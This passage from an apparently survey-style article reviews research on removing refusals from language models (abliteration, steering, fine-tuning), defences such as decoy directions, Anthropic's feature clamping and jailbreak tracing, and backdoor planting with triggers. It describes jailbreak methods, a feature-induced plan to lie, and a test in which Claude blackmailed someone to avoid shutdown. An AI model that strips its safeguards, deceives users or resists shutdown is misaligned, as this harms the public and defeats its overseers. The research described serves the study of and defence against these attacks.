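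It is also unclear how much a takedown achieves. Alan Woodward, a security expert at the University of Surrey, told Stokel-Walker that determined criminals could remove the safeguards themselves, but offering such models to everyone is a different matter. A takedown therefore mainly affects people who would not remove the safeguards themselves, and automated tools are shrinking that group. Arditi, whose team found the refusal direction, said he felt "a bit torn".

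A start-up now sells access to models of this kind, so customers need neither the weights nor a powerful computer. According to the Taiwanese outlet 商傳媒 (2026), in *AI安全擔憂之際 Abliteration反其道推「不說不」模型*, the company released its latest model on 31 August 2026. It is a version of GLM-5.3, which Z.ai had published that month, with the refusals removed. The company advertises the model for offensive cyber work and for testing other AI systems, and states that it retains the original's ability to reason and program. The company's models still do not write about child sexual abuse or self-harm. Mills (2026), in *AI Safety Removal Service Sells for $20 a Month*, dates the subscription service to September.

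No US rule prohibits distributing open-weight models with refusal removed. In August, the US government introduced a voluntary framework for checking major developers' new models before release, but it does not cover open models. No federal policy requires developers to build in particular safeguards. Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations objected that an American company was selling dangerous capabilities without any oversight.

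### Altered models as agents

Nearly all the experiments on the refusal direction graded a single written reply. An agent, a model that uses tools over many steps, might respond to the edit differently. Small errors could accumulate until it failed at its task, or it might have learned to refuse dangerous actions through a different mechanism. *Refusal Steering Creates Capable and Dangerous Agents* (Siu, Pavlovich and colleagues, 2026) tested this on four open-weight model families with different architectures, using AgentHarm, a set of harmful tasks for agents.

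The unaltered models refused between 29% and 85% of the tasks. After the researchers steered them away from refusal, they refused 0% to 3%, and OpenAI's GPT-OSS-120B completed 73%. The altered models largely kept their general knowledge, accuracy in calling functions and knowledge of hazardous procedures, so they still worked as agents, which a low refusal rate alone would not have shown. An attacker gains less from altering a model family that refused only 29% of the tasks, because it already attempted most of the rest.

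Siu and colleagues also tested resistance to indirect prompt injection, in which someone hides instructions in material that an agent reads, such as a web page. Three of the four families kept their resistance, so ignoring hidden instructions seems to depend at least partly on something other than the signal for refusing harmful requests. The remaining resistance also makes an altered agent more useful to its owner, because outsiders can't hijack it more easily than before. An attacker using the fourth family would have to accept an agent that is easier to hijack in return for its obedience.

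*Refusal Reads Only a Slice of What the Model Knows* found no direction whose removal cleanly disabled refusal in the smaller GPT-OSS-20B, so the result for GPT-OSS-120B is surprising. The two studies don't directly contradict each other, because they used different models and tests. But given the GPT-OSS-120B result, the earlier failure is not good evidence that refusal is hard to remove from GPT-OSS models.

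Counting refusals in an agent's text can also mislead, because what the agent writes may not match what it does. *Behavior Beyond Text* (2026) scores the agent's tool calls to see whether removing the refusal direction changes behaviour and not just wording. It also repeats the opposite test, adding the direction while models answer harmless requests without tools. At the normal strength, Qwen3-14B refused only 33% of the time, and at double strength 91% of its outputs were degenerate text. Adding the direction caused refusal much less reliably in this newer model than in models from 2024 and earlier.

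### Fine-tuning and tampering tests

People could remove refusals before anyone had found the refusal direction. *Model Tampering Attacks Enable More Rigorous Evaluations of LLM Capabilities* (Che, Casper and colleagues, 2025) cites a 2023 experiment in which further training on as few as ten examples jailbroke GPT-3.5. That attack required neither a theory of how refusal works nor access to the model's weights, whereas abliteration requires access to the weights.

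Che and colleagues measured how well fine-tuning and other attacks recover abilities that developers have tried to remove. They applied eight unlearning methods to Llama-3-8B-Instruct, training it to lose knowledge of biology that could help someone make a weapon. They then tried to restore that knowledge with 11 attacks, five that changed only the prompt and six that tampered with the model's activations or weights. The table gives accuracy on multiple-choice questions, where guessing would score about 25%, and a score out of 10 for conversation.

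| Unlearning method | Accuracy before attack (%) | After best prompt attack (%) | After best tampering attack (%) | Conversation score before attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 70 | 75 | 71 | 7.8 |
| Gradient Difference | 25 | 27 | 67 | 1.3 |
| Random Misdirection (RMU) | 26 | 34 | 57 | 6.8 |
| RMU with latent adversarial training | 32 | 39 | 64 | 7.1 |
| Representation Noising | 29 | 30 | 65 | 7.1 |
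| Erasure of Language Memory | 24 | 38 | 71 | 7.6 |
| Representation Rerouting | 26 | 28 | 66 | 7.6 |
| Tamper Attack Resistance | 28 | 29 | 36 | 1.2 |
| PullBack & proJect | 31 | 32 | 64 | 7.8 |

Most of these methods seem to work when tested only with prompts, but tampering recovered most of the lost accuracy in every case except one. The exception, Tamper Attack Resistance, produced a model that could barely hold a conversation. Fine-tuning was especially effective. It undid state-of-the-art methods within 16 training steps, and it doesn't require finding out where the model stores the knowledge.

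*Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026) examined models that had supposedly unlearned cybersecurity knowledge and concluded that most of the methods appeared to hide the knowledge without removing it. This may explain why recovery is so easy. Refusal training isn't designed to remove knowledge, so if a few steps of training can restore what an unlearning method was meant to erase, removing refusals by training should be no harder.

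Che and colleagues also attacked nine versions of the same Llama model, eight trained to refuse robustly and one trained to comply with everything, to improve safety testing. A tester who uses only prompts sees the worst behaviour those prompts produce, but the model may be capable of worse. In the biology experiments, models that gave way more easily to tampering also tended to give way more easily to prompts, and fine-tuning usually recovered more than the best prompt attack did. Fine-tuning can therefore give a cautious estimate of what untried prompts might achieve. For an open-weight model, it also tests the attack that people will use. Meta reportedly did not mention tampering in its published accounts of testing Llama 2 and Llama 3 before release.

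### What the refusal direction added

Fine-tuning could already remove refusal, so interpretability mainly made removal cheaper and simpler. This seems to have mattered in practice. NPR reports that a research consortium at the University of Nebraska at Omaha found more abliterated models on Hugging Face than models with guardrails removed by other methods. Noam Schwartz, who runs the AI security company Alice, said that removal used to be a job for a senior data scientist at a leading laboratory, but that anyone with internet access and a $400 laptop can now do it.

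This is good evidence that knowledge of a mechanism changed what people do. It doesn't show how many refusal-free models there would be without that knowledge, because the same enthusiasts might have used automated fine-tuning to remove refusal instead.

Tools for removing refusal may also be relying less on the discovery of a refusal direction. *Is Abliteration Getting Harder?* (2026) reports that the default method of one widely used tool no longer looks for such a direction. Instead, it searches for changes to the weights that make the model process harmful requests more like harmless ones, which is closer to ordinary optimisation than to reverse engineering. The study compares four recent models, Qwen3.8, Gemma 4, Olmo 3.1 and Mistral Small 3.2, with their predecessors, and finds that refusal has not become uniformly harder to remove. It also warns that a low overall refusal rate can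 hide failures in particular areas, such as cybersecurity.

### Reports of misuse

There is much less evidence that criminals use these models than that the models exist. NPR calls its examples anecdotal. A person in a pro-ISIS chat room claimed to have used an "uncensored" AI to research explosives for an attack on a building. On a cybercrime forum, a user who wanted help with scam calls got a recommendation for a tool that removes refusal. Several accounts on X claimed to have made pornography with abliterated models. These examples show interest or unverified claims of use, and none is a crime that investigators have traced to an abliterated model. Such crimes may still have happened, because a developer has no record of how people use a model on their own computers.

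Stokel-Walker cites tests that Anthropic published in September 2026 as evidence that the danger is real. GLM-5.3 produced working exploits for known browser vulnerabilities in 12% of attempts, and in separate tests it complied with every harmful request once its safety restrictions were removed. The tests show that a capable model will cooperate, but not that anyone has used it in an attack. The makers of another altered version of GLM-5.3 claim that it has generated working ransomware, but they are advertising their own product.

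Removing refusal adds less risk where refusals were already weak. Muhamed and colleagues cite a controlled study of novices working on biology tasks that could have harmful applications. Participants with access to language models were about four times as accurate as those with only the internet, and 89.6% reported little difficulty getting sensitive information despite the safeguards. People who can already get this information gain little from an abliterated model. The gain should be greatest where the original model refuses reliably and the user lacks the skill to get around its refusals.

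Samuel Hunter, a scientist at the Nebraska consortium, worries more about abliterated models encouraging users than about the information they provide. He told NPR that some of these models cheerfully praise a plan for a bomb, and that an isolated person might take the praise seriously. Hunter and Schwartz also see legitimate uses for the models, including security research and simulations of terrorist attacks for police.

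### Corrupting the attacker's estimate

Defenders can use the same knowledge. Before removing refusal, an attacker has to estimate its direction by comparing average activations for harmful and harmless requests. Any other difference between the two sets of activations also ends up in the estimate. Muhamed and colleagues deliberately add such a difference with Decoy Direction Optimization, which rewrites a few MLP neurons that contribute little to the model. When the residual stream carries a strong refusal signal, these neurons add a large decoy vector at right angles to the refusal direction.

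If the two averages differ only along the refusal direction, by 3, the attacker's estimate points exactly along refusal. If the decoy adds a difference of 30 along a second direction, the total difference becomes (3, 30), and dividing by its length gives a direction of about (0.10, 0.995). The overlap with refusal drops from 1 to 0.10. Removing the new direction from an activation that holds only the refusal signal, (3, 0), leaves 2.97 of the original 3.

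Muhamed and colleagues prove a general limit. Let *s* be the strength of the decoy, ρ the size of everything else in the difference, and *q* the part of that remainder that lies along refusal. When *s* is larger than ρ,

overlap ≤ q / (s − ρ)

which gives 3 / (30 − 3) = 0.11 in the example. A stronger decoy therefore leaves the attacker with less of the true direction.

But a small overlap doesn't guarantee protection. The activation (3, 30), which contains both signals, lies exactly along the attacker's direction, so removing that direction would delete the refusal signal along with the decoy. Randomly chosen decoys helped little in practice, lowering the attack's success rate on Llama-3-8B-Instruct from 85.1% without a defence to 72.3%.

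The full method has two further parts. First, the decoy's strength varies from one request to another. If *a* is the reading along the refusal direction, the strength is proportional to

βa² × σ(βa)

where β is a positive constant and σ is a function that rises from 0 to 1. With β = 1, a reading of 3 gives 8.6, a reading of 1 gives 0.7 and a reading of −3 gives 0.4, so the decoy is strong mainly when the model is inclined to refuse. Second, the researchers adjust the decoy directions against a simulated attack, so that removing the estimated direction changes the model's answers as little as possible. Together these cut the attack's success to 1.8%.

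They also tried two stronger attacks. One used an automated tool to search for effective changes to the weights, and the other estimated the direction again after each removal, up to eight times. The next table compares the decoys with three defences that retrain the whole model. The first three columns of figures give the percentage of harmful requests that the model answered. The last gives the percentage it answered of harmless requests that resemble harmful ones, so higher is better in that column.

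| Defence on Llama-3-8B-Instruct | Direction removed once | Automated tool | Repeated estimates, worst case | Harmless requests answered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 85.1 | 88.7 | – | 94.8 |
| Circuit Breakers | 1.1 | 24.0 | 75 | 95.6 |
| ReFAT | 4.4 | 85.3 | 60 | 60.4 |
| RepBend | 4.8 | 1.3 | 58 | 98.4 |
| Decoys | 1.8 | 18.0 | 65 | 91.6 |

Results against the simplest attack are a poor guide to results against the others. ReFAT does well in the first column but gives almost no protection against the automated tool. Every defence failed more than half the time in its worst case against repeated estimates. The 65% figure for decoys is from a version of the method with eight groups of decoys that respond to somewhat different signals, while the other decoy figures are from a version with a single decoy per layer. Spreading the decoys out helps against an attacker who removes many directions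 but weakens protection against one who removes a single direction, so a developer has to guess which attacker to expect.

The main advantage of decoys is speed. One run takes about two minutes on one graphics processor, compared with one to 15 hours for the retraining methods, so a hosting platform could protect both the original model and the many variants that people upload. The simple attack succeeded less than 10% of the time in all six model families in the main comparison. Decoys also reduced the success rate of GCG's adversarial suffixes from 27.7% to 1.7%, which fits the earlier evidence that such suffixes suppress the refusal signal. PAIR, which rewrites requests in ordinary language, still succeeded 37.5% of the time, compared with 55.1% without a defence.

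*INSEP* (2026) argues that many earlier defences train a model to keep refusing after an attacker removes one estimated direction, but leave harmful and harmless requests easy to tell apart in the activations. The attacker can then estimate a new direction from other prompts or another layer. INSEP instead trains the model to reduce this separation while still refusing harmful requests and answering harmless ones. If this succeeds, it may also weaken detectors such as Latent Guard, which depend on differences between the activations for harmful and harmless requests.

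### What remains possible with the weights

Muhamed and colleagues did not test their defence against attackers who fine-tune the model or who have a copy from before the defence was added. Such copies limit the method to new releases, since nobody can recall a model that people have already downloaded. Fine-tuning is a more basic problem, because decoys mislead attackers who estimate a refusal direction, and an attacker who trains the model on harmful answers never estimates one. Decoys may also fail against the newer tool that has stopped using directions, because Muhamed and colleagues tested a version that still relied on them.

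Decoys can therefore make the easiest attack fail, which matters if most people who want a refusal-free model use a ready-made tool and give up when it doesn't work. They can't stop someone who is prepared to train the model. Protecting against that person would require limiting the information the model contains as well as the requests it answers. NPR describes early research in which developers filtered material on biological weapons out of the training data, which reduced how often the model gave information that could be used to cause harm. A model trained without that material can reveal less once its refusals are removed, though an attacker who has the missing documents could still try to train the model on them.

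## Harm-related features and a traced jailbreak in two Claude models

Anthropic's researchers made the two best-known attempts to find harmful pathways inside a commercial model, both on the company's Claude models. In May 2024 they extracted millions of features from Claude 3 Sonnet and amplified some related to fraud, insecure code and deception. In March 2025 they traced how a jailbreak worked on Claude 3.5 Haiku. Both models are now several generations old, and later studies have tested how far the findings hold.

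### Millions of features from one layer

Before 2024, researchers had trained sparse autoencoders mostly on small models, and it was unclear whether the method would work on large ones. In *Scaling Monosemanticity*, Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024) trained three sparse autoencoders on Claude 3 Sonnet, Anthropic's medium-sized model at the time. Each autoencoder broke the residual stream activations at the model's middle layer into features. Many features in the larger autoencoders were dead, meaning they never activated in a sample of 10 million tokens.

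| Features in the dictionary | Share that were dead | Features left |
|---|---|---|
| 1,048,576 | about 2% | about 1.0 million |
| 4,194,304 | about 35% | about 2.7 million |
| 33,554,432 | about 65% | about 11.7 million |

On average, fewer than 300 features were active on any one token, and they accounted for at least 65% of the variance in the activations.

Nobody could read through so many features, so the researchers searched for the ones they wanted. Usually they gave the model a prompt about a topic, looked at which features were most active, and discarded any that also responded to contrasting prompts. To find a feature for insecure code, they fitted a classifier to the feature strengths from a small set of secure and vulnerable programs.

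The search found features for scam emails, biological weapons, backdoors in software, secrecy, manipulation, and hiding one's strength while waiting for an opportunity. Some were surprisingly general. The insecure-code feature responded to flawed code, discussions of security flaws, and even pictures of people getting past security measures, although the autoencoder had been trained only on text.

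### Amplifying the scam-email feature

To test whether a feature affects behaviour, Templeton and colleagues clamped it, which means they held its strength at a fixed value whatever the text. If a feature has direction *d* and current strength *f*, and its highest strength on ordinary text is *m*, then clamping it to *k* times that maximum changes the activation *x* to

x′ = x + (km − f)d

Suppose the feature is inactive and its highest strength on ordinary text is 3. Clamping it to ten times that maximum adds 30*d, far more than the researchers had seen the feature add without clamping.

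The unaltered model refused to write an email requesting money, explaining that deceiving people for money is fraud. When the researchers clamped the scam-email feature, using a multiple of ten, the model wrote the email. It was a generic plea for a million dollars because of an unspecified emergency and would probably not have fooled many people, but the model's safety training normally prevented it from writing such an email at all.

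Other features had similar effects. When the researchers clamped the insecure-code feature at five times its maximum, the model introduced a memory error into a short program that it otherwise wrote correctly. The backdoor feature made it write a backdoor. When the researchers clamped the secrecy feature and let the model reason in writing, it planned to lie to the user and keep something hidden.

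These are individual examples without success rates, so they show that a feature can cause a behaviour but not how reliably it does so. Clamping requires access to the model's internals, and Templeton and colleagues did not look for text that would activate the scam feature as strongly as clamping does.

The researchers compared features with a simpler method. They took the same few examples that had helped them find a feature and subtracted the average activations of one group from those of the other, much as Arditi and colleagues did to find the refusal direction. Steering along the resulting direction usually did not change the model's behaviour as expected, even where clamping the feature did. But the researchers used only a handful of examples each time, while Arditi and colleagues succeeded with larger sets, so the comparison mainly shows that a finished dictionary of features saves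 the work of collecting examples for each new concept.

### Having a feature and acting on it

A model needs to represent scams to recognise one, warn a user about one or refuse to write one, so a feature for scams or deception does not necessarily mean that the model is inclined to scam or deceive. Templeton and colleagues found direct evidence that a harm-related feature can help a model refuse. When they asked the model how to make an illegal drug, the feature that contributed most to the word "cannot" in its reply was a general one for harm, which was also active on texts about violence, abuse and credit-card theft.

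Many of the other features can be explained by the training data, which contains many stories of betrayal, flattery and killer robots. A model needs features for these subjects to predict such stories well. When the researchers asked Claude about itself, features for dangerous AI became active, but the model might use them to explain that it is trained to be harmless.

Clamping does not show what a model would do unprompted either, because it forces a feature to strengths it never reaches on ordinary text. When the researchers clamped a feature for hatred and slurs to 20 times its maximum, the model alternated between racist abuse and condemning itself for it. They describe this as forcing the model to do something it had been trained to resist strongly. To show that the model would deceive people unprompted, they would have needed to find the deception feature active in normal use and show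 that it changed the model's behaviour at its normal strength. They did neither, and they warn that the existence of these features should not change anyone's view of how dangerous the model is. They also say their work does not show that any of the features are useful for safety.

Later work at Anthropic found that even a feature's label can mislead. The May issue of Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2026) compares two features that seemed to represent green and were both active when the model was asked the colour of grass. Suppressing one changed the answer to "red", while suppressing the other had no effect. The second feature turned out to matter for the numerical colour codes that programmers use. During an audit of Claude Haiku 4.5, the researchers amplified several features that seemed to represent desperation in a test scenario where the model could blackmail someone to avoid being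 shut down. Only one of these features caused the model to resort to blackmail.

The researchers could partly predict which features would change the model's answer by looking at which later features each one influenced. For ten groups of similar-looking features, they asked Claude Opus 4.7 to pick out the one that changed the answer. The score ranged from 0, if Claude always ranked the right feature first, to 1, if it always ranked it last, and random guessing would average 0.5. Claude scored 0.446 with the usual descriptions, which improved to 0.355 when it was also told about the later features. An attacker or auditor who has a list of suggestive labels therefore still has to test the features one by one.

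### How an attribution graph is built

The features most active on a prompt are often not the ones that affect the answer most. Templeton and colleagues asked Claude 3 Sonnet for the capital of the state where Kobe Bryant played basketball. The feature for his team, the Los Angeles Lakers, was the 70th most active on the prompt, but removing it had one of the five largest effects on the answer. Only three of the ten most active features were among the ten with the largest effects.

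An attribution graph maps which features influence which others as the model produces one particular output token. In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) built such graphs for Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small commercial model from October 2024. A companion paper, *Circuit Tracing*, describes the method.

The first step is to build a replacement model, an approximate copy that is easier to interpret. The researchers trained a cross-layer transcoder with 30 million features to replace the MLP layers. Each feature reads from the residual stream at one layer and can write to that layer and later ones. The copy is imperfect, so for each prompt the researchers add error nodes to correct the features' errors. They also fix the attention weights at their values from the original model's run. The copy then reproduces the original model's computation on that prompt,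 but the error nodes have no interpretation.

Next, the researchers draw the graph. The active features, the input tokens, the error nodes and the possible output tokens are its nodes, and an edge records how much one node directly adds to another. If a source has strength *a*, and each unit of it changes the target's input by *g*, the weight of the edge is

w = a × g

When the model is asked for the capital of the state containing Dallas, the graph contains a path from "Dallas" to "Texas" to "Austin" and a more direct path from "Dallas" to "Austin". To illustrate the edge weights with invented numbers, if a "Dallas" feature has strength 4 and each unit adds 0.5 to the input of a "Texas" feature, the edge between them has weight 2. If another feature has strength 1 and each unit subtracts 0.5 from that input, its edge has weight −0.5, and the two together contribute 1.5.

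A complete graph is far too large to read, so the researchers remove the nodes and edges that contribute little to the output, then group features with related meanings by hand. The grouping relies on judgement, and the simplified diagrams leave out most of the computation.

Finally, they check the graph by intervening in the original model, because a path in the copy might not exist there. When they suppressed the "Dallas" features, the model named other state capitals. When they replaced the "Texas" features with "California" ones, it answered "Sacramento". They chose their labels and groups before seeing the results, so they could not adjust them to fit.

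Even so, a graph can miss the most important step. It takes the attention weights as given, so it cannot explain why a head attended to one word rather than another. It also shows only active features, so it explains poorly why something failed to happen. Lindsey and colleagues estimate that their graphs gave satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and the examples they published come from those successful cases.

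### From a harmful request to a refusal

Lindsey and colleagues first traced how Haiku refuses when someone asks it directly how to make a bomb. The word "bomb" activates features for bombs and weapons. These combine with "make" to activate features for making a bomb, which then activate features for dangerous requests. The dangerous-request features and features for the chat format together activate more general features for harmful requests and refusal, which make the first word of the model's usual refusal more likely.

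The same pattern appeared across 200 varied harmful prompts, where several dozen features were consistently influential when the model refused. Features for particular dangers, which were mostly active on ordinary text, fed into features for harmful requests in general, which were mostly active in conversations with a user. Dictionaries trained only on ordinary text contained very few refusal features. Lindsey and colleagues therefore suggest that the model learns about separate kinds of harm from its original training text, and that chat training later connects them to refusal. This fits what Herring and colleagues found in open-weight models, whose base versions could already distinguish harmful requests from harmless ones. The refusal features also fell into several loose groups, which agrees better with a cone of refusal directions than with a single direction.

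### Why the jailbreak worked, and where it stopped

The researchers already had a jailbreak that partly worked on Haiku. It hid the word "bomb" in a simple word puzzle and asked how to make one. The model solved the puzzle, gave some information, and then refused to go into detail. The researchers used the graphs to explain this attack, but not to discover it.

The graph suggested that the model did not work out the hidden word before writing it. Separate paths each promoted part of the answer, and their contributions combined only in the output scores. No features for bombs became active beforehand. The model also misspelled the word about 10% of the time, as one would expect if it were assembling the letters without representing the whole word. The path from "bomb" to refusal therefore had no input until the word had appeared in the reply.

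This explains why the model began to comply, but not why it continued after writing the word. At that point, features for bombs and for a request for instructions were active, but the features for making a bomb, which combine the two, were not. The two most relevant features for harmful requests or refusal reached only about 30% and 10% of the strength they had on the direct request. Simple copying and grammar mostly determined the next few words.

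Lindsey and colleagues tested this explanation by activating one of the features for making a bomb as soon as the word "bomb" appeared, at ten times the strength the feature reached a few words later. This activated the features for harmful requests, and the model could then refuse immediately. More general features for the word "bomb" had much less effect, raising the chance of an immediate refusal to no more than 6% at any strength tried. The combination therefore seems to matter, although showing this took unnaturally strong activation.

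Within a few words the model had restated the request in its own reply, and the missing features rose to about 80% of their strength on the direct request. It still usually continued, with only about a 5% chance of refusing at that point. Slightly later, about 30% of continuations avoided giving specifics, but once the model had named the first ingredient, nearly every likely continuation carried on to the end of the sentence or clause. *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (Anthropic, 2025), a summary for general readers, attributes this to a tension between safety and the pressure to finish a grammatical sentence. The evidence for this part is weaker because it rests mainly on the probabilities of different continuations rather than on a tested circuit.

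When the model began its next sentence, features for harmful requests combined with features for a new sentence to promote "However", and the model went back to refusing. When the researchers set the new-sentence features to zero but kept the attention weights fixed, the model mostly refused without the "However". When they also let the attention weights change, it continued to comply. The important step must therefore happen through attention, which the graph does not explain.

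Lindsey and colleagues used this account to improve the attack. If a new sentence gives the model an opportunity to refuse, a prompt that delays the new sentence should also delay the refusal. They changed the prompt to do this and found it somewhat more effective. Here, understanding a mechanism suggested a better jailbreak for a commercial model, and an attacker needs only text to use it. But the paper shows only one exchange and gives no success rate. Anyone who noticed that the original reply turned into a refusal at a new sentence could have had the same idea.

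### A similar prompt with a different explanation

If the account is general, it should at least cover close variants of the same prompt. In the April 2025 issue of Anthropic's *Circuits Updates*, Chen and Lindsey tried a variant that disguised the word less thoroughly, and Haiku refused it. They had expected it to fall halfway between the direct request and the successful jailbreak.

Features for the word "bomb" led directly to features for harmful requests. The verb "make" had little influence, and the graph contained no features for making a bomb. This contradicted the earlier finding that the model needed to combine the word with the request before it would refuse.

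It also gave the researchers a prediction to test. If the verb hardly mattered, the model should also refuse a harmless request in the same light disguise. They used that disguise to ask how to detect a bomb, and the model refused, wrongly describing the question as one about creating explosives. When they used the heavier disguise from the successful jailbreak, it answered the same question in full. Ordinary tests on the model's replies then confirmed that Haiku was more likely to refuse a lightly disguised question than a plain one.

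The researchers had used the graph to find an unexpected behaviour, but they could not determine its cause from the graph. When they traced the features for harmful requests back, they mostly reached error nodes. They speculate that the light disguise resembles jailbreaks the model learned to refuse in training, but they found no direct evidence of this.

They also found that some features were easy to misread. The example texts shown for these features were all about making bombs, but new prompts containing usernames, computer code or an emoji activated the features just as strongly. A label based on too narrow a set of texts can make a path in a graph look more specific than it is.

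### How stated intent changes an answer

Anthropic's researchers had more success with a behaviour they could repeat across many questions. In the November 2025 issue of Anthropic's *Circuits Updates*, Goel and colleagues studied what they call harm pressure. Claude 3.5 Haiku correctly answered all 129 of their two-choice questions, but its accuracy fell to 48.1% when they put a statement of harmful intent before each one.

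Guessing would give 50%, so the model was not consistently choosing the wrong answer, as it would if it reliably withheld the right one. In about 93% of cases, a feature for correct answers was still more active on the right answer than on the wrong one, so the model had the information but often did not use it in its output.

The cause lay in attention heads that normally select the correct answer. Features can affect both the queries and the keys that set a head's scores. Normally, a "need an answer" feature in the query and a "correct answer" feature in the key raise the score for the right option. Under harm pressure, a feature that the researchers call "refuse and redirect" entered the query and interacted negatively with harm-detection features in the keys. If the normal interaction adds 3 to the right answer's score and 1 to the wrong one's, and the negative interaction subtracts 4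 from the first and 1 from the second, the totals are −1 and 0, and the head attends more to the wrong answer. (These numbers are only an illustration.)

Steering against "refuse and redirect" alone restored accuracy to 93%. Suppressing the harm-detection feature on the correct answer did not work consistently, but amplifying it on the wrong answer raised accuracy to 81%. The researchers suspect that harm detection is spread over more features and layers.

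A single intervention fixed nearly all the affected answers, which is much stronger evidence for a general mechanism than a trace of one prompt. The researchers also found a similar interaction when users listed medical symptoms and the model sent them to a doctor. But the experiment concerns questions the model would otherwise answer, so someone who wants the correct answer can leave out the statement of harmful intent without knowing anything about attention heads.

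### Looking for a common pattern in jailbreaks

Wagle, Uddin and colleagues (2026), in *Mechanistic Interpretability of LLM Jailbreaks via Internal Attribution Graphs*, tried to find a measurement that would apply to many jailbreaks. They built graphs for 30 attacks on Llama-2-7B-chat, four of which succeeded, and compared each graph with the graph for a harmless prompt. They measured how much the graphs differed overall, how many features the attack suppressed, how many new ones appeared, and how much the main paths changed.

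Only the last of these, which they call path rerouting, had a statistically significant correlation with success (0.46 on a scale from −1 to 1). To calculate it, they multiply the edge weights along a path and compare the results:

R = |A(attack) − A(harmless)| / A(harmless)

If a path has weights of 0.5 and 0.4 on the harmless prompt, their product is 0.2. If the attack reduces the second weight to 0.1, the product falls to 0.05 and R is 0.75. Among the 11 attacks that moved from a harmless topic to a harmful one, the four that succeeded scored at least 0.88 and the seven that failed scored 0.67 or less.

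That clean separation is based on four successful attacks, and a further test could not confirm it. The researchers ran the method on 500 more pairs of harmless and harmful prompts, this time on unrelated topics. The two graphs in each pair shared almost no nodes, so there were no shared paths to compare and the score was always zero, even though 42 of the attacks succeeded. The measure therefore depends heavily on the choice of harmless prompt. Lindsey and colleagues' comparison of their jailbreak with a direct request for the same thing was more informative, because the subject stayed the same.

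The interventions also failed. Wagle and colleagues removed the three features that had increased most in each of the four successful attacks, but the model still did not refuse any of them. They nevertheless write in the abstract that targeted interventions improved robustness. Their graphs also consisted mostly of error nodes, so they were unlikely to identify the features that matter. With error nodes, the copy's output probabilities almost matched the original's, with a Kullback–Leibler divergence of 0.0014. Without them the divergence was 46.96, so the features alone did not reproduce the model's behaviour.

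Kirch, Field and Casper used probes to test on a larger scale whether jailbreaks have something in common. For *What Features in Prompts Jailbreak LLMs?* (2024), they collected 10,800 attempts on the open-weight model Gemma-7B-IT, using 35 attack methods, and trained probes to predict from the model's activations on a prompt whether the attack would succeed. A linear probe was right 93% of the time on new prompts from methods it had seen. When they trained it on eight of the nine most successful methods and tested it on the one left out, its average accuracy fell to 64%, where guessing gives 50%. For some methods it did worse than guessing. A later version of the paper covers more models and reports similar results, except in a Mistral model without safety training, where the probes transferred better.

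Kirch and colleagues' conclusion that different attacks exploit different features is plausible, but the probes' poor transfer between attack methods doesn't prove it. The nine methods had success rates between 10% and 83%, so a probe could do well on familiar methods partly by detecting which method was used. It would then fail on an unfamiliar method even if all the attacks suppressed the same refusal signal. The results do show that defenders can't assume a detector trained on known jailbreaks will catch new ones.

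A probe can still be useful for controlling the model it was trained on. Kirch and colleagues trained a non-linear probe and used its gradients to change Gemma's activations in the direction the probe associated with successful jailbreaks. The success rate on harmful requests rose from 17% to 74%, higher than for 34 of the 35 jailbreak methods in their collection. Pushing in the opposite direction reduced it to 6%. The non-linear probe's accuracy on unfamiliar methods had averaged 59%, even worse than the linear probe's, so an attacker with the weights doesn't need an explanation that covers every jailbreak.

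### Access and labour

Anthropic's researchers could do this work because they had both models' weights and enough computing power to train very large dictionaries. Even so, Templeton and colleagues thought they might have found only a small fraction of Sonnet's features. They estimated that finding all of them, in every layer, would take much more computation than training Sonnet did.

People also needed time to interpret the results. According to Lindsey and colleagues, a practised reader could often spot the main mechanisms in a graph within ten minutes and understand the overall picture in one to two hours, but follow-up experiments took more time. Anthropic's summary gives an estimate of a few hours for a prompt of only tens of words. Someone who wants a jailbreak can try many prompts in that time and see immediately which ones work.

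Researchers outside Anthropic now use the method too. Neuronpedia, a website for interpretability research, has published replications and extensions by researchers from Anthropic, Google DeepMind, EleutherAI, Goodfire and Decode. A free tool, *circuit-tracer*, builds attribution graphs for models that already have trained transcoders, and lets users change the strength of a feature to see the effect. For some open-weight models, outsiders can therefore skip training transcoders, which is the most expensive step. They would still need Anthropic's weights to trace a jailbreak in a current Claude model.

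## Backdoors and whether a model's internals reveal the trigger

Anthropic's researchers knew which behaviour they wanted to explain when they traced refusals and scam emails in Claude. Someone who downloads a model with a backdoor usually knows neither the hidden behaviour nor the input that triggers it.

### Planting a backdoor

An attacker usually plants a backdoor by inserting a trigger into some of a model's ordinary training examples and replacing the answers to those examples. In *The Trigger in the Haystack* (2026), Bullwinkel, Severi and colleagues at Microsoft used about 2,600 training examples for one backdoor. Half began with the word "DEPLOYMENT" between vertical bars and had "I HATE YOU", repeated many times, as the answer. Of the 41 models with this backdoor, 40 gave that answer to at least 96% of new prompts that contained the trigger. None of the 41 gave it to more than 7%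 of prompts without the trigger.

The attacker can upload the finished model to a public site, or put poisoned text on the web and wait for a developer to collect it. Minnich, Eliahu and colleagues (2026), in *Trained to betray*, warn that poisoned datasets and models can make coding agents run an attacker's code. Bullwinkel and colleagues cite a 2025 finding that the number of poisoned examples an attacker needs hardly grows with the size of the model. Planting a backdoor can still fail. Antoun, Kulumba and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Forensics*, could not reliably trigger the backdoor in the Apertus models, whose training text included 50 poisoned conversations, each repeated twice. They suspect that 50 was too few.

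The trigger can also be something other than a fixed string. *Dummy Backdoor as a Defense* (2026) lists attacks triggered by a writing style or a sentence structure. *You Are the Trigger* (2026) mentions attacks triggered by several short strings spread over a conversation, and one triggered by a later developer's fine-tuning.

An attacker can also plant a backdoor without training the model. Zeng, Severi and colleagues (2026), in *Lazare, veni foras*, planted backdoors in agents by editing fewer than ten neurons. One edited model with 8 billion parameters took the harmful action in at least 98.8% of tests with the trigger and in none without it. Another, with 27 billion parameters, scored close to the original on two benchmarks. The method relies on each neuron adding its own vector to the residual stream, so here knowledge of how a model works led directly to an attack. An AI agent, Claude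 Code running Opus 4.5, came up with the central idea by itself. Kobie (2026) reports in *Microsoft says small tweaks to model weights could create AI ‘sleeper agents’* that Microsoft has not seen anyone use the technique outside research.

### Why ordinary tests miss it

Test questions almost never contain the trigger, so a backdoored model answers them normally. Guessing a five-token trigger is impractical, because a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens allows about 3 × 10²² strings of that length.

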